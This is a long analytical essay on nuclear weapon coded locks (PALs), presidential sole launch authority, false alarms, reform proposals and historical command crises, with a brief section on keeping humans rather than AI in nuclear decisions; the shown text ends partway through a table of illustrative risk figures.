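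Attempts to revive the cooperation seem to have failed for political rather than technical reasons. General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter stating that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, favored resuming the work. He could get Bush administration officials to agree to "legal" but not, after the Cox report, to "beneficial", and neither side gave way.

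Hecker's account supports Ding on what engineers need from each other, but it also suggests that contact was too limited for work on locks partly because the government had restricted it.

The Russian case fits Ding's argument better. American and Russian weapon laboratories began exchanging visits in 1992, and in December 1994 their governments agreed to share technical information on warhead safety and security. The laboratories had started with basic science, which Hecker calls the best place to build trust. But helping Russia was also politically easy after the Soviet collapse, because Americans feared that its weapons might be lost or stolen. The United States also had less to give away to Russia than to China. It had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so their scientists met as peers, while China had carried out about 45 and had more to learn from seeing any part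 of an American design. Someone who thought only about proliferation risk would have predicted the same decisions.

Kennedy's officials shared what they knew with the Soviet Union during the Berlin and Cuban crises, when the two countries' weapon engineers had almost no ties. This is good evidence that countries can share simple technology without trusting each other. It is weaker evidence against the rival explanation, since sharing a simple idea also reveals few secrets. Complexity, risk and trust varied together in most of the four cases, and four cases are too few to separate their effects. It is still plausible that political will alone is not enough to transfer a complex lock.

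### Hidden switches and outside advice

The New York Times reported in November 2007 that the Bush administration had debated offering Pakistan PALs after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some American officials feared teaching Pakistan too much about American weapons, while the Pakistanis suspected that an American device might contain a secret "kill switch". The suspicion was reasonable, because a buyer can't easily be sure that its own code is the only signal that affects a lock. To rule out a hidden switch, Pakistani engineers would have had to take the device apart and understand it completely, which the American officials wanted to prevent. The United States instead gave Pakistan equipment and training for guarding its weapons.

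A country can avoid the hidden switch by building its own lock and asking a more experienced country to comment on it. In 1973, American officials discussed a similar arrangement with France, though for warheads in general rather than locks specifically. *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011) describes "negative guidance", in which the French would explain what they were doing and the Americans would tell them when they were going wrong. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, said the United States could "critique what you are doing".

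The method can reveal a great deal even if the adviser only ever says "no", because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough, in principle, to pick out one design from about a million (2^20). Advice of this kind was controversial in Washington, and Burr finds it unclear when the French began to receive it. WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* treats the declassified papers as confirmation that they did, and notes that former President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had mentioned the technique in his memoirs.

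The political scientist Richard Ullman exposed the program of U.S. nuclear aid to France in 1989. The White House confirmed that it had shared some nuclear weapons information with France since 1972 but denied breaking the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. The French insisted that their forces did not depend on foreign technology. The aid that Nixon approved in 1971 covered nuclear safety, but there is much less evidence that it covered locks.

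Peter Feaver, who with Peter Stein had counted the mechanical locks in Europe, objected to sharing locks for a different reason. New nuclear states often keep their warheads in pieces, partly because their leaders don't trust their own officers. If another country gives those leaders a lock they trust, they may feel safe enough to assemble the weapons and issue them to troops, losing the protection of storing the parts separately. Locks had similarly made it easier for the United States to disperse its own weapons in Europe.

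This objection is good when a state still stores its weapons in parts and has no strong military reason to assemble them, as was probably true of Pakistan in 2001. It is much weaker once a state has decided to put missiles on submarines, because the crew will then have complete weapons whether or not anyone supplies a lock.

### Britain's trusted officers

Britain had nuclear weapons before PALs existed and worked closely with American designers, so it could presumably have had locks if it had wanted them. In 1966 chief scientific adviser Solly Zuckerman told Defence Secretary Denis Healey that the government needed "some form of 'ironclad' control". The Royal Navy answered that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might defy clear orders. *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, a copy on the HarpGamer forum of a November 2007 BBC *Newsnight* report, records the exchange.

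Neither the Royal Navy nor the Royal Air Force fitted PALs to its nuclear weapons. The RAF kept its nuclear bombs at air bases until it withdrew them in 1998. According to a blog post by Smith (2007), airmen could arm the bombs by turning a bicycle lock key.

The Ministry of Defence gave the BBC a different reason for leaving PALs off its Trident submarines. It said PAL-type safeguards were "not relevant" because a launch requires a coordinated effort by key people in a crew of 150 (AFP, *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report*, 2007).

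Rear Admiral John Gower, a former submarine commander and senior nuclear policy official, writes in *United Kingdom* (2019) that the British system has no PALs because of the country's "last resort" policy. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the captain of every missile submarine. The captain may open it only after a long series of checks, and only if an attack appears to have destroyed the government and its means of sending orders. If he also needed a code from London, the letter would be useless in the one situation it was written for. Gower deduces that each submarine sails with all the information it needs to launch.

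Britain relies on procedures to prevent misuse. Only the prime minister or a nominated deputy can order a launch, and two people handle the order at every later stage. On the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate and decode it with separate sets of cryptographic material. The missiles have had no targets loaded since 1994, and the submarine is normally at several days' notice to fire. These last two measures lower the risk of a hasty launch but wouldn't stop a crew that had decided to fire on its own.

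The official reasons don't apply to all the weapons. A crew of 150 doesn't protect a bomb in a bunker, and the last-resort policy doesn't explain why bombs at air bases had no locks. The Navy also didn't really answer Zuckerman, since a lock is meant for the rare officer who can't be trusted and doesn't insult the rest. The British position is defensible for submarines, though. American submarines carry the same type of missile and have apparently needed a code from outside since about 1997, but the United States is much larger and has more ways to send the code after an attack.

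The lack of a lock also reassures people who worry about Britain's independence. UK Defence Journal's *Britain has full operational control over Trident* cites it as evidence that the United States could not block a British launch. British aircraft may soon be less independent. In June 2025 the government announced that it would buy twelve F-35A fighters and join NATO's nuclear mission, which uses American bombs in American custody. British airmen worked under a similar arrangement from 1958 to 1963, when they operated American Thor missiles under dual-key control.

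### Rival claims to command

Deciding which of two governments is lawful can be as hard as deciding whether a government still exists, as a British captain opening the last-resort letter must. When French generals in Algeria rebelled against President Charles de Gaulle in April 1961, his government had a nuclear device at its test site there. A history of PALs at Columbia University quotes an account in which Paris ordered the device detonated so that the rebels could not take it. De Gaulle could have waited if the device had been locked and the code kept in Paris. Historians disagree about how far the revolt determined the timing of the test.

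In August 1991, Soviet officials in Moscow who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms confined him to his holiday house in Crimea and cut his communications, including the link to the briefcase he would have used to authorize a nuclear launch. The two other briefcases belonged to Dmitry Yazov, the defense minister and one of the plotters, and Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff. The officers who carried Gorbachev's briefcase soon took it back to Moscow.

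The briefcases conveyed permission to launch, while the General Staff controlled the codes that unblocked the missiles. For about three days, the lawful president could not approve a launch, and his opponents controlled much of the system for ordering one. The locks could still have stopped a mutinous missile regiment, but not the General Staff, whichever side it took, because the codes would have worked as well for the president's captors as for the president.

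The commanders of the rocket forces, the air force and the navy reportedly agreed among themselves to ignore any launch order from the plotters. The evidence comes largely from the later recollections of men who had an obvious interest in saying they had been on the winning side, and nothing suggests that the plotters wanted to launch anything. If they had, the obstacle would have been the commanders' judgment about whose orders were lawful. On December 25 Gorbachev resigned, and legitimate control of the weapons passed that evening to Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, without any change to the locks.

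Ukraine became independent with about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, but Moscow kept the codes. At Minsk in December 1991, the former Soviet republics agreed that the Russian president would decide on any use of the weapons, with the agreement of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The locks prevented Ukraine from launching without Moscow's codes, but they did not enforce Moscow's obligation to get Ukraine's agreement. Because Moscow could launch without a code from Ukraine, Ukrainian leaders sought a technical means of blocking a launch from their soil.

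Many of the officers who looked after the missiles took an oath to Ukraine in 1992. If they had tried to gain control of the weapons, Kyiv could have called them the lawful custodians of national property and Moscow could have called them thieves, each with some justification. The codes gave Moscow control without settling that dispute.

Ukraine was also about as well placed to defeat the locks as any opponent could be, because it had the weapons, time, and factories that had built some of the missiles. Estimates of how long it would have needed to gain control ranged from months to more than a year, but it never seriously tried. The locks gave diplomats time to negotiate, and in 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

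### What is publicly known now

Under Russia's official nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Other accounts of Russia's controls are mostly inference. Western specialists, relying heavily on interviews with former Soviet officers, believe that crews can't launch strategic missiles without codes held by the General Staff. It is less clear how well locks protect Russia's shorter-range weapons. When President Vladimir Putin announced in 2023 that Russia would station some of these in Belarus, he said that Russia would keep control of them, as the United States does with its bombs in Europe, but he did not say whether a code would enforce this.

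China officially says that its nuclear forces act only on the orders of the Central Military Commission, the country's highest military body. There is little public evidence that its weapons have locks. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suggested that Russia might already have helped China with PALs, but this was a guess. His later review of Russian publications found that the two countries' weapon laboratories had cooperated extensively, chiefly on weapon science rather than safety or security. The question is becoming more urgent because the Pentagon estimated in December 2025 that China had loaded more than a hundred missiles into its new silos, and any that carry warheads are no longer protected by separate storage. Official talks between the United States and China on nuclear security have lapsed, according to NTI (2026), though experts from both countries met near Beijing in July 2026.

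India declared in 2003 that only its civilian political leadership could authorize nuclear retaliation. Outside analysts have long inferred that it enforced this rule much as Truman did, by keeping the fissile cores in civilian hands and away from the missiles. That arrangement is impossible on a submarine at sea, and India announced in 2018 that its first missile submarine had completed a deterrence patrol. If its missiles carried warheads, control must have depended on codes, procedures or both, but the government has said little about which.

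Pakistan has said more about its locks than India or China. Samar Mubarakmand, one of its leading weapon scientists, said in 2004 that each warhead had a code lock, and military officials have made similar claims. American officials judged in 2001 that Pakistan probably stored its weapons as separate components. Together, code locks and separate storage would protect the arsenal well, but Pakistan has since developed the Nasr, a short-range missile for use against advancing troops. Commanders would have to send it forward with its warhead fitted, so a code lock would be the main physical barrier to unauthorized use, and no outsider has been able to confirm that the lock exists.

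## Authorized launches, which the locks do not restrain

In every country with coded locks, someone has the authority to have them opened. In the United States that person is the president. According to the Congressional Research Service, he may ask his commanders for advice but needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear strike, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him.

This sole authority is older than the locks and grew out of a similar worry. President Truman took control of the bomb in August 1945, and in 1948 his National Security Council adopted a paper that left decisions on its use to the "Chief Executive". Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, writes that Truman wanted to keep a trigger-happy general from causing needless devastation. Before the locks existed, the only realistic way to do that was to reserve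 the decision for himself. The locks later added a physical barrier against generals acting on their own, but neither measure restrained the president.

### From the president to the missile crew

Suppose satellites detect missiles rising from Russia. Teams at Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, and at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, judge how likely the attack is to be real. If they are confident enough, officers bring the president into an emergency conference. The head of Strategic Command then briefs him on his options, sometimes in as little as 30 seconds, according to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018).

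A military aide who stays near the president carries the "football", a satchel containing the war plans and a short menu of strikes that lawyers have already reviewed. The president can choose from the menu, ask for another option if there is time, or wait. Advisers who are on the call can argue with him, but Blair reports that key advisers have often failed to join in time, both in exercises and in real alerts.

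Once the president has chosen, his order has to pass these checks:

| Step | What the check establishes |
|---|---|
| The president reads a code from his card to the Pentagon's command center | The speaker is the president |
| Crews compare codes in the launch message with codes in their safes | The message is genuine |
| Crews enter the unlock code from the message | The code is correct |
| Missile crews turn their keys | At least two of the five crews in a squadron are carrying out the order |

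None of these checks concerns whether missiles are really coming, or whether the president's response to them makes sense.

The message to the crews is about 150 characters long and contains the strike plan, the launch time, and the codes for authenticating the order and unlocking the weapons. The command center can send it within about a minute. Minuteman missiles could leave their silos as little as two minutes after the crews receive it, and submarines could fire after about fifteen. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

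Blair points out that the command centers hold every code in that message. When the codes match, a crew knows that a command center sent the order but only assumes that the president gave it. So even the check on the president's identity depends on the honesty of the officers who carry it out.

Strategic Command's rules for testing its forces treat opening the lock as one of the tasks that crews must finish in time. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a June 2020 instruction that Hayes's organization, the Nautilus Institute, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The instruction requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything necessary "to commit a nuclear weapon when directed" within a time limit. That limit covers everything from the transmission of the message to the release of the weapon, including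 decoding, authentication and PAL operations. A crew that received a valid order and decided not to fire would presumably count as a failure, as would a crew with a broken radio.

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of nuclear command, describes PALs as deliberate friction that allows for final human oversight. The instruction offers little support for this, and Sandia's engineers also wanted the lock to open soon after a proper order arrived. Hays is more convincing when he separates the PAL from the decision to launch and calls the PAL the last technical safeguard on the weapon itself.

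Strategic Command also calculates the probability that a warhead will reach its target:

P(arrival) = P(survives until launch) × P(system works) × P(penetrates defenses) × (1 − P(hits terrain on the way))

Hayes observes that this calculation begins after someone has issued a proper order. It also leaves out the chance that crews will fail to receive the order or carry it out. If the formula gave 80 percent, for example, and crews succeeded 90 percent of the time, the real figure would be 72 percent. He worries that this kind of overconfidence could make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons, which is possible but hard to assess while the numbers are classified. Neither the testing manual nor the published accounts of the launch sequence include a check on the president's judgment, though we shouldn't expect to find one in a testing manual.

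### Eisenhower's advance permissions

Presidents can authorize launches in advance and leave the decision to commanders. At a meeting in February 1956, Eisenhower asked his National Security Council to imagine a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack, and asked whether he would not use every weapon he had. That April, Eisenhower gave air defense forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. Instructions he approved in 1959 went further and allowed certain senior commanders to respond to a major attack if they could not reach the president, or had no time to.

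This practice, called predelegation, enlarged the set of people who could lawfully start a nuclear war without any change to the weapons. A commander who fired on his own judgment before he had this permission would have committed unauthorized use, but once he had it, the same act was an authorized launch in the right circumstances. A lock would have stopped him only if he lacked the code.

In January 1961, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a commander facing "a substantial Russian military action" could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative if he couldn't reach the president. Kennedy left in place the instructions that allowed this.

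Until 1968, if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, standing orders also called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China, even if China had done nothing. All of President Lyndon Johnson's advisers at a meeting that October recommended changing the orders, and he did. Among other changes, he told commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

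Later presidents withdrew the remaining permissions. The last formal one, which let the commander of NORAD use low-yield weapons to defend American or Canadian territory, apparently ended in 1992, though many of the records are still secret. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits. Better communications also made advance permission less necessary, because commanders could reach the president quickly.

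### A genuine order on a false alarm

On November 9, 1979, data from a training tape got into NORAD's live warning system, and the screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers convened a conference to assess the threat, found no attack and did not escalate the matter. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced false reports of incoming missiles, and some American bomber crews started their engines before officers identified the error. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, apparently because it had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported it as such.

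Blair writes that even the serious close calls of the Cold War never reached an American president. This is good evidence that the people who staffed the warning centers did their jobs well, but it is not evidence about the locks, which had no part in stopping any of these alarms.

If one of the American alarms had convinced the president to launch, every check in the launch sequence would have worked properly. His code would have confirmed his identity, and the crews would have received a genuine order with the right codes to unlock the weapons. The error would have been in the information he used to decide, and nobody further down the line would have had a reason or a procedure for examining it.

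A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine about 15. Analysts estimate that this leaves the president less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch, and Blair puts it at about six. President Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope".

Even a very good warning system can mislead a president if real attacks are much rarer than false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a surprise attack comes once in a thousand years on average, and a false alarm convincing enough to reach the president comes once in fifty. In a thousand years there would be one real alarm and twenty false ones, so each alarm would have a 1 in 21 chance of being real. An attack is more likely in a severe crisis, so the same alarm would then be much more likely to be real, but a president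 would also be most inclined to believe a false one.

William Odom, a member of the White House national security staff, made a more technical case in the fall of 1979 against firing Minuteman missiles on warning. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), he argued that the sensors were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack, and that the missiles fired in response would be aimed at "empty Soviet silos". His superiors kept the option anyway. Under Reagan, official policy was to leave Soviet planners unsure what the United States would do, without relying on launching on warning in an "irrevocable manner".

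Defenders of prompt launch reply, correctly, that it is only an option and the president can wait. According to the Congressional Research Service, they also argue that he and his advisers would be unlikely to interpret an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. But Blair, who spent years studying these procedures, says officers practiced "jamming" the president, or pressing him for a quick decision, in exercises as late as 2018. He also says that presidents had by then received several warnings of ambiguous threats, because there were more missile launches to track than ever. If so, it is less reassuring that some Cold War alarms never reached the president.

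### Hering, Schlesinger and Milley

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a Minuteman launch officer, asked how he could know that an order from the president was legal, considered and sane. He kept asking, and the Air Force removed him. In *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, Wellerstein (2017) draws on Hering's journal from the time and suggests that the case shows what the Air Force meant by a "reliable" officer.

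Suppose that the Air Force had kept Hering, and he had refused to turn his key. His crew could not have voted to launch, but any two of the other four crews in the squadron could still have launched its missiles. To stop them, at least four of the five crews would have had to refuse. If each crew independently had a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance of this would be

5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0005,

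or about one in 2,200. Even if every crew tossed a coin, the missiles would launch about 81 percent of the time. (All the crews would see the same message, so their refusals might well not be independent.) Requiring two votes protects against a rogue crew. Requiring no more than two ensures that the missiles still launch if several crews are dead, out of contact or unwilling.

A conscientious crew would also have had little information for judging an order. Blair recalled in *Q&A*, an interview with Jacobson (2018), that a launch officer had "no latitude to question an order". Two people in a bunker don't know why the president wants to fire, and they can't learn the reason from the unlock code in the message.

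The next summer, with President Nixon close to resignation and behaving erratically, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger reportedly told military officials to check with him or with Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, before carrying out a nuclear order from Nixon. This might have stopped an order phoned to the Pentagon late at night, if the officer who took the call had remembered to check and been willing to keep the president waiting. An officer who preferred to obey Nixon could have ignored the instruction, and once the order had gone to the crews, Schlesinger could not have stopped it by refusing.

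Schlesinger's legal position depended on whether he was in the chain of command. A Pentagon directive from that period ran the chain from the president to the secretary, which gave him a formal argument. Hays still describes the president and the secretary as sharing legal authority over nuclear use. But under 2015 Air Force doctrine, the order goes from the president through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and William Perry, a former secretary of defense, said flatly that the secretary was not in the chain. Wellerstein finds this convincing, and the Congressional Research Service agrees that the president needs no one's concurrence. Even if Schlesinger was in the chain, Nixon could have fired him.

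General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, acted on a similar fear after a mob attacked the Capitol on January 6, 2021. He told officers involved in nuclear command to call him if President Donald Trump gave a nuclear order. He also called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not planning an attack, so that China would not misread American intentions and fire first.

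Milley later told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the "chain of command". His role was to help authenticate an order and make sure the president was "fully informed". He could therefore have insisted on joining the call, asked questions and argued, and this might have been enough with a president who was confused or merely angry. He had no power to veto the order of one who listened and went ahead. (The doctrine that sends orders through the chairman seems to mean his staff, who run the command center.)

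Schlesinger and Milley both understood that the best time to stop a bad order is before the command center sends it. Kehler says that if a president called without warning and asked for a nuclear strike, the officers there would have a duty to ask why. They must also refuse an illegal order. These duties are a safeguard against a president who suddenly decides to start a war, a scenario that Kehler and Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, both consider extremely unlikely.

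Weaver is more worried about a president who is "erratic in a war". A nuclear strike is easier to justify legally in wartime, and an order can be lawful and still be a terrible mistake. Military law punishes officers who disobey a lawful order, and in wartime the punishment can be death. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to refusal. Blair adds that Strategic Command would receive the launch order at the same time as the crews, so an attempt to cancel it would almost certainly come too late.

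### Could a lock bind the president?

A lock that the president could not open alone would be easy to build. Suppose the unlock code is a twelve-digit number, C. A technician picks a random twelve-digit number, R, gives R to the president, and gives a second official C − R (adding a trillion if the answer is negative). The lock opens when someone adds the two numbers and enters the last twelve digits of the result. Neither number alone makes the code easier to guess, whereas knowing six of its digits would.

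The command centers would also have to give up the codes, since their staff can now send a complete launch message without getting a number from anyone. Otherwise the president could order them to send it, and the second official's share would not be needed.

Building a system that requires a second official's consent is easier than deciding who should give it. Suppose that officers can reach any given official in time 90 percent of the time. They would then have a 90 percent chance of reaching the president, but only an 81 percent chance of reaching both him and the second official. If any one of three deputies can give the second consent, the chance rises to almost 90 percent. But if each deputy has a 30 percent chance of approving a reckless order, the president has about a 66 percent chance of finding one who will. Adding deputies makes consent easier to get for justified and reckless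 orders alike, so it doesn't solve the always/never problem. The most serious objection to requiring a second consent for retaliation is that an attack on Washington might kill all the deputies at once.

Knight-Boyle raises other problems with giving a second official a veto. The usual candidate is the secretary of defense, whom the president chooses and can dismiss. In October 1973 the attorney general and his deputy left office rather than fire the prosecutor investigating Nixon, but a third official agreed to do it. The secretary is also unelected, so letting him veto an elected president's decision is awkward in a democracy. And if the two disagreed during an attack, the country might be unable to respond.

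The case against requiring a second person's consent is much weaker when the United States would be using nuclear weapons first. A president who starts a nuclear war usually chooses when to start it, so he can generally spare an hour to persuade someone else. Deterring a nuclear attack depends on the threat to retaliate, which a rule about first use would not affect. But the United States also threatens first use to deter non-nuclear attacks, and a rule that made this threat less believable would weaken that deterrence somewhat. Some cases would also be hard, such as when an enemy missile seems about to launch.

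In 1981, Harvard law professor Roger Fisher proposed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* putting the code in a capsule implanted beside the heart of a volunteer, who would follow the president around carrying a butcher knife. To get the code, the president would have to kill the volunteer personally. Fisher reported that friends in the Pentagon were horrified, because having to kill someone might distort the president's judgment and he "might never push the button".

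Fisher's proposal leaves the president with sole authority, which he can still use quickly, but he has to kill the volunteer himself before he orders the deaths of millions. This might well stop a president who was acting on impulse or treating the decision as an abstraction, but it would be less likely to stop one who believed, because of a false alarm, that he was saving the country. The reply from the Pentagon also has some force, since an enemy might doubt that the president would go through with a justified retaliation. Still, the thought experiment shows that a code can be made emotionally harder to use without giving anyone else a share of the decision.

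So the limit is partly chosen and partly technical. Governments have chosen to build locks that open on one person's authority, and they could build locks that require two people or ten. Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have this decision, and that "history had given him this power". Strictly speaking, though, a second code would not restrain the legitimate principal. It would replace the president with a new principal made up of two people. The lock would still open if the same false alarm convinced them both, because no arrangement of codes can establish that a warning is true or that a decision is wise.

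### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress who want to limit the president's power to launch nuclear weapons have mostly tried to do it by law. In January 2025, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced a bill, H.R. 669 in the House and S. 192 in the Senate, that would require congressional approval for a nuclear first strike. In May, Representative Scott Peters introduced H.R. 3564, which would require the secretary of defense to certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal. H.R. 2603 and S. 1219 would make it American policy not to use nuclear weapons first. H.R. 8902 would direct the secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if there was no declaration of war, but it would not let Congress block the order.

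None of these has changed the president's authority to order a nuclear launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (January 2026) still described the nuclear command system, which by some estimates comprises 250 separate systems, as supporting the president's exercise of that authority.

The Markey-Lieu bill has the clearest principle behind it, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and using nuclear weapons first would plainly start one. But the Constitution also makes the president commander in chief, and it is unresolved whether Congress can limit his power to launch, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS*. Blair notes that once Congress had approved the use of nuclear weapons in a war, the president could still make a terrible decision alone months later.

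The national security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman propose that the secretary of defense confirm that a first-use order really came from the president, and that the attorney general certify that it is legal. Blair considers this one of the strongest proposals of its kind, partly because it would also help against hackers forging a presidential order. Betts and Waxman would waive both requirements "under conditions of enemy attack". The exception is sensible, but a president deceived by a false alarm would believe it applied.

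Requiring consent therefore helps mainly with an impulsive president, while giving the president more time is more useful when he has been deceived. Perry and Tom Collina, an arms control advocate, would take land-based missiles off alert and end the option of launching on warning. Weaver objects that Minuteman guidance systems often fail to restart after a shutdown, and that in a crisis Russia and the United States might race to put their missiles back on alert. The first problem seems fixable in a new missile. The second is harder to fix, although submarines that can survive an attack reduce the advantage of winning such a race.

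Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best system available as long as nuclear weapons exist, and she means this as a criticism of the weapons. That seems too pessimistic about first use, where requiring a second person's consent has the fewest drawbacks. But she is probably right to be pessimistic about the politics. Blair, who supported reforms, was also pessimistic in 2018 about getting them through Congress.

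### Keeping a human in control

Governments have found it easier to agree that the decision should stay with a human. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China reached a nonbinding agreement in Lima that people, not artificial intelligence, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, treats the agreement as the start of a consensus but questions whether later governments will follow through.

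The United States, Britain and France promised in a 2022 working paper to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, without mentioning AI. The State Department put similar language into a draft declaration on military AI but left it out of the final version. Section 1638 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision.

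These commitments mainly concern a machine that would launch weapons by itself. In 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. However, General Anthony Cotton, the head of Strategic Command, had told the Senate that March about opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". Cotton also promised that a human would remain in the loop.

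Shanahan is more concerned about AI in the ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems that shape what a president believes. A flawed model might misidentify an object, an analyst might rely on the result, and the president might never learn that software had contributed to the warning. The president could then order a launch based on false information, even though the decision was still under human control.

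## How much danger the locks removed

A PAL can't reduce the risk of an authorized launch, so its value depends on how likely unauthorized use would have been without it. No one is known to have detonated a nuclear weapon without authority, either before President Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962 or since, so the record doesn't show how much the locks reduced that risk.

### A record with no events

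If an event has a constant yearly rate r, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). This falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/n, which statisticians use as a 95 percent upper bound on the rate. The bound is about 18 percent a year for the 17 years from 1945 to 1962, and about 5 percent a year for the 64 years from 1962 to 2026.

The 18 percent and 5 percent figures are the highest rates the record leaves plausible, not estimates of the actual rates. The second is lower only because it covers a longer period. Both would be unchanged if nobody had ever built a lock and there had still been no unauthorized detonations, so the difference between them does not measure the locks' effect.

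The record is very slight evidence that the locks were effective. Suppose the risk was 0.2 percent a year without locks and 0.01 percent with them. The chance of 64 years without an event would be about 88 percent without locks and 99 percent with them. Someone who was initially 50 percent confident that the locks worked this well should become about 53 percent confident. Bringing the upper bound down to 0.2 percent a year would take 1,500 years without an event.

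The year 1962 is also a poor dividing line. The Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964) came with a schedule of locks needed through 1966. Many tactical weapons still had no locks in 1974, Minuteman crews knew their code until 1977, and missile submarines apparently had no coded control until about 1997. The period before 1962 is also too short. The United States started producing sealed weapons only in 1957, so it had complete weapons in large numbers without coded locks for only about five years before Kennedy's order. The upper bound for five years is 60 percent a year, which is too high to be of almost any use.

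It would be better to compare locked and unlocked weapons in service at the same time, but no public inventory makes this possible. Britain's record is a rough substitute. The Royal Air Force kept bombs without PALs until 1998, and there is no known case of anyone misusing one. But Britain had far fewer weapons than the United States, so we would expect no misuse there even if the risk per weapon was fairly high.

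### Cases where a lock might have mattered

Individual incidents are more informative than the totals. A lock prevents a detonation only if someone without the code has the weapon, wants to use it and would otherwise succeed. In the known cases, at least one of these conditions was not met, or the evidence is disputed.

Turkey is a recurring example. In 1960, after a military coup there, congressional staff told State Department officials that coup leaders might seize "one or more of the inadequately protected weapons". They also said that General Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, had twice almost ordered all the weapons out of the country. Norstad denied this, according to records published by the National Security Archive. He said that officers had only checked that a routine evacuation plan was up to date, and that he had not known about the check at the time. The records describe no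 attempt to take a weapon, so the episode is weak evidence that a lock would have prevented a detonation.

The Cyprus crisis of 1974 is a stronger case, because many of the weapons had no PALs and some allied commanders reportedly wanted the weapons. But apparently nobody took one. Henry Kissinger assured the British foreign secretary that the weapons in Greece and Turkey "had been secured". A year later, as Turkey was taking over American bases, General George Brown reported that "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", presumably the storage sites. Secretary of Defense Schlesinger planned to avoid a "nasty incident" by telling the Turks there had been a mistake and removing the weapons. Locks would have helped if the guards and diplomacy had failed. But the guards and diplomacy worked, which suggests that locks would have made less difference than the danger of the situation implies.

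A lock might have been decisive on the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban missile crisis. The submarine had been out of contact with Moscow for two days, and the American navy was dropping practice depth charges to force it to the surface. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out the conflicting accounts. The captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and in some versions another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to let him fire it. If the torpedo had needed a code from Moscow, the crew could not have fired it whatever Arkhipov did. But the submarine's communications officer later said that they were never close to firing it intentionally. Sources also conflict on whether the crew needed an order from Moscow to fire. If they didn't, the Soviet navy would presumably have given them the code too.

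Locks can also stop a loyal crew that wrongly believes it has an order. In 1966 a French Mirage IV bomber took off with a nuclear weapon after a short circuit made a display show a message to launch immediately. A lock helps in such a case because a faulty display is very unlikely to produce the right code, though we don't know how many other checks this crew would have had to pass before attacking. John Bordne, an American missile operator on Okinawa, recalled receiving a mistaken order to launch 32 missiles in October 1962. Others dispute his account, and a lock would have helped only if the people who sent the order by mistake had not sent the codes with it.

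Ukraine is probably the best case in which locks were in place. Without them, it would very likely have had a usable arsenal as soon as the Soviet Union collapsed. It is much less clear that the locks prevented a detonation, because Ukraine never seriously tried to gain control of the weapons.

Baum and colleagues list 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war and classify only four under unauthorized detonation. These are the 1991 Soviet coup, attempts by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to obtain nuclear weapons or materials in Russia, apparent attempts by al-Qaeda to do the same, and an offer by Pakistani scientists to help al-Qaeda. None of the four accounts suggests that a lock stopped anyone. The list is incomplete, and governments may be keeping other attempts secret.

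### The share of danger that a lock addresses

Some invented figures show how much depends on the mix of risks. Suppose a lock prevents 95 percent of unauthorized use and does nothing about the other two risks:

| Yearly risk | Mostly authorized launch: no lock | With lock | Mostly unauthorized use: no lock | With lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized use | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.7% | 0.035% |
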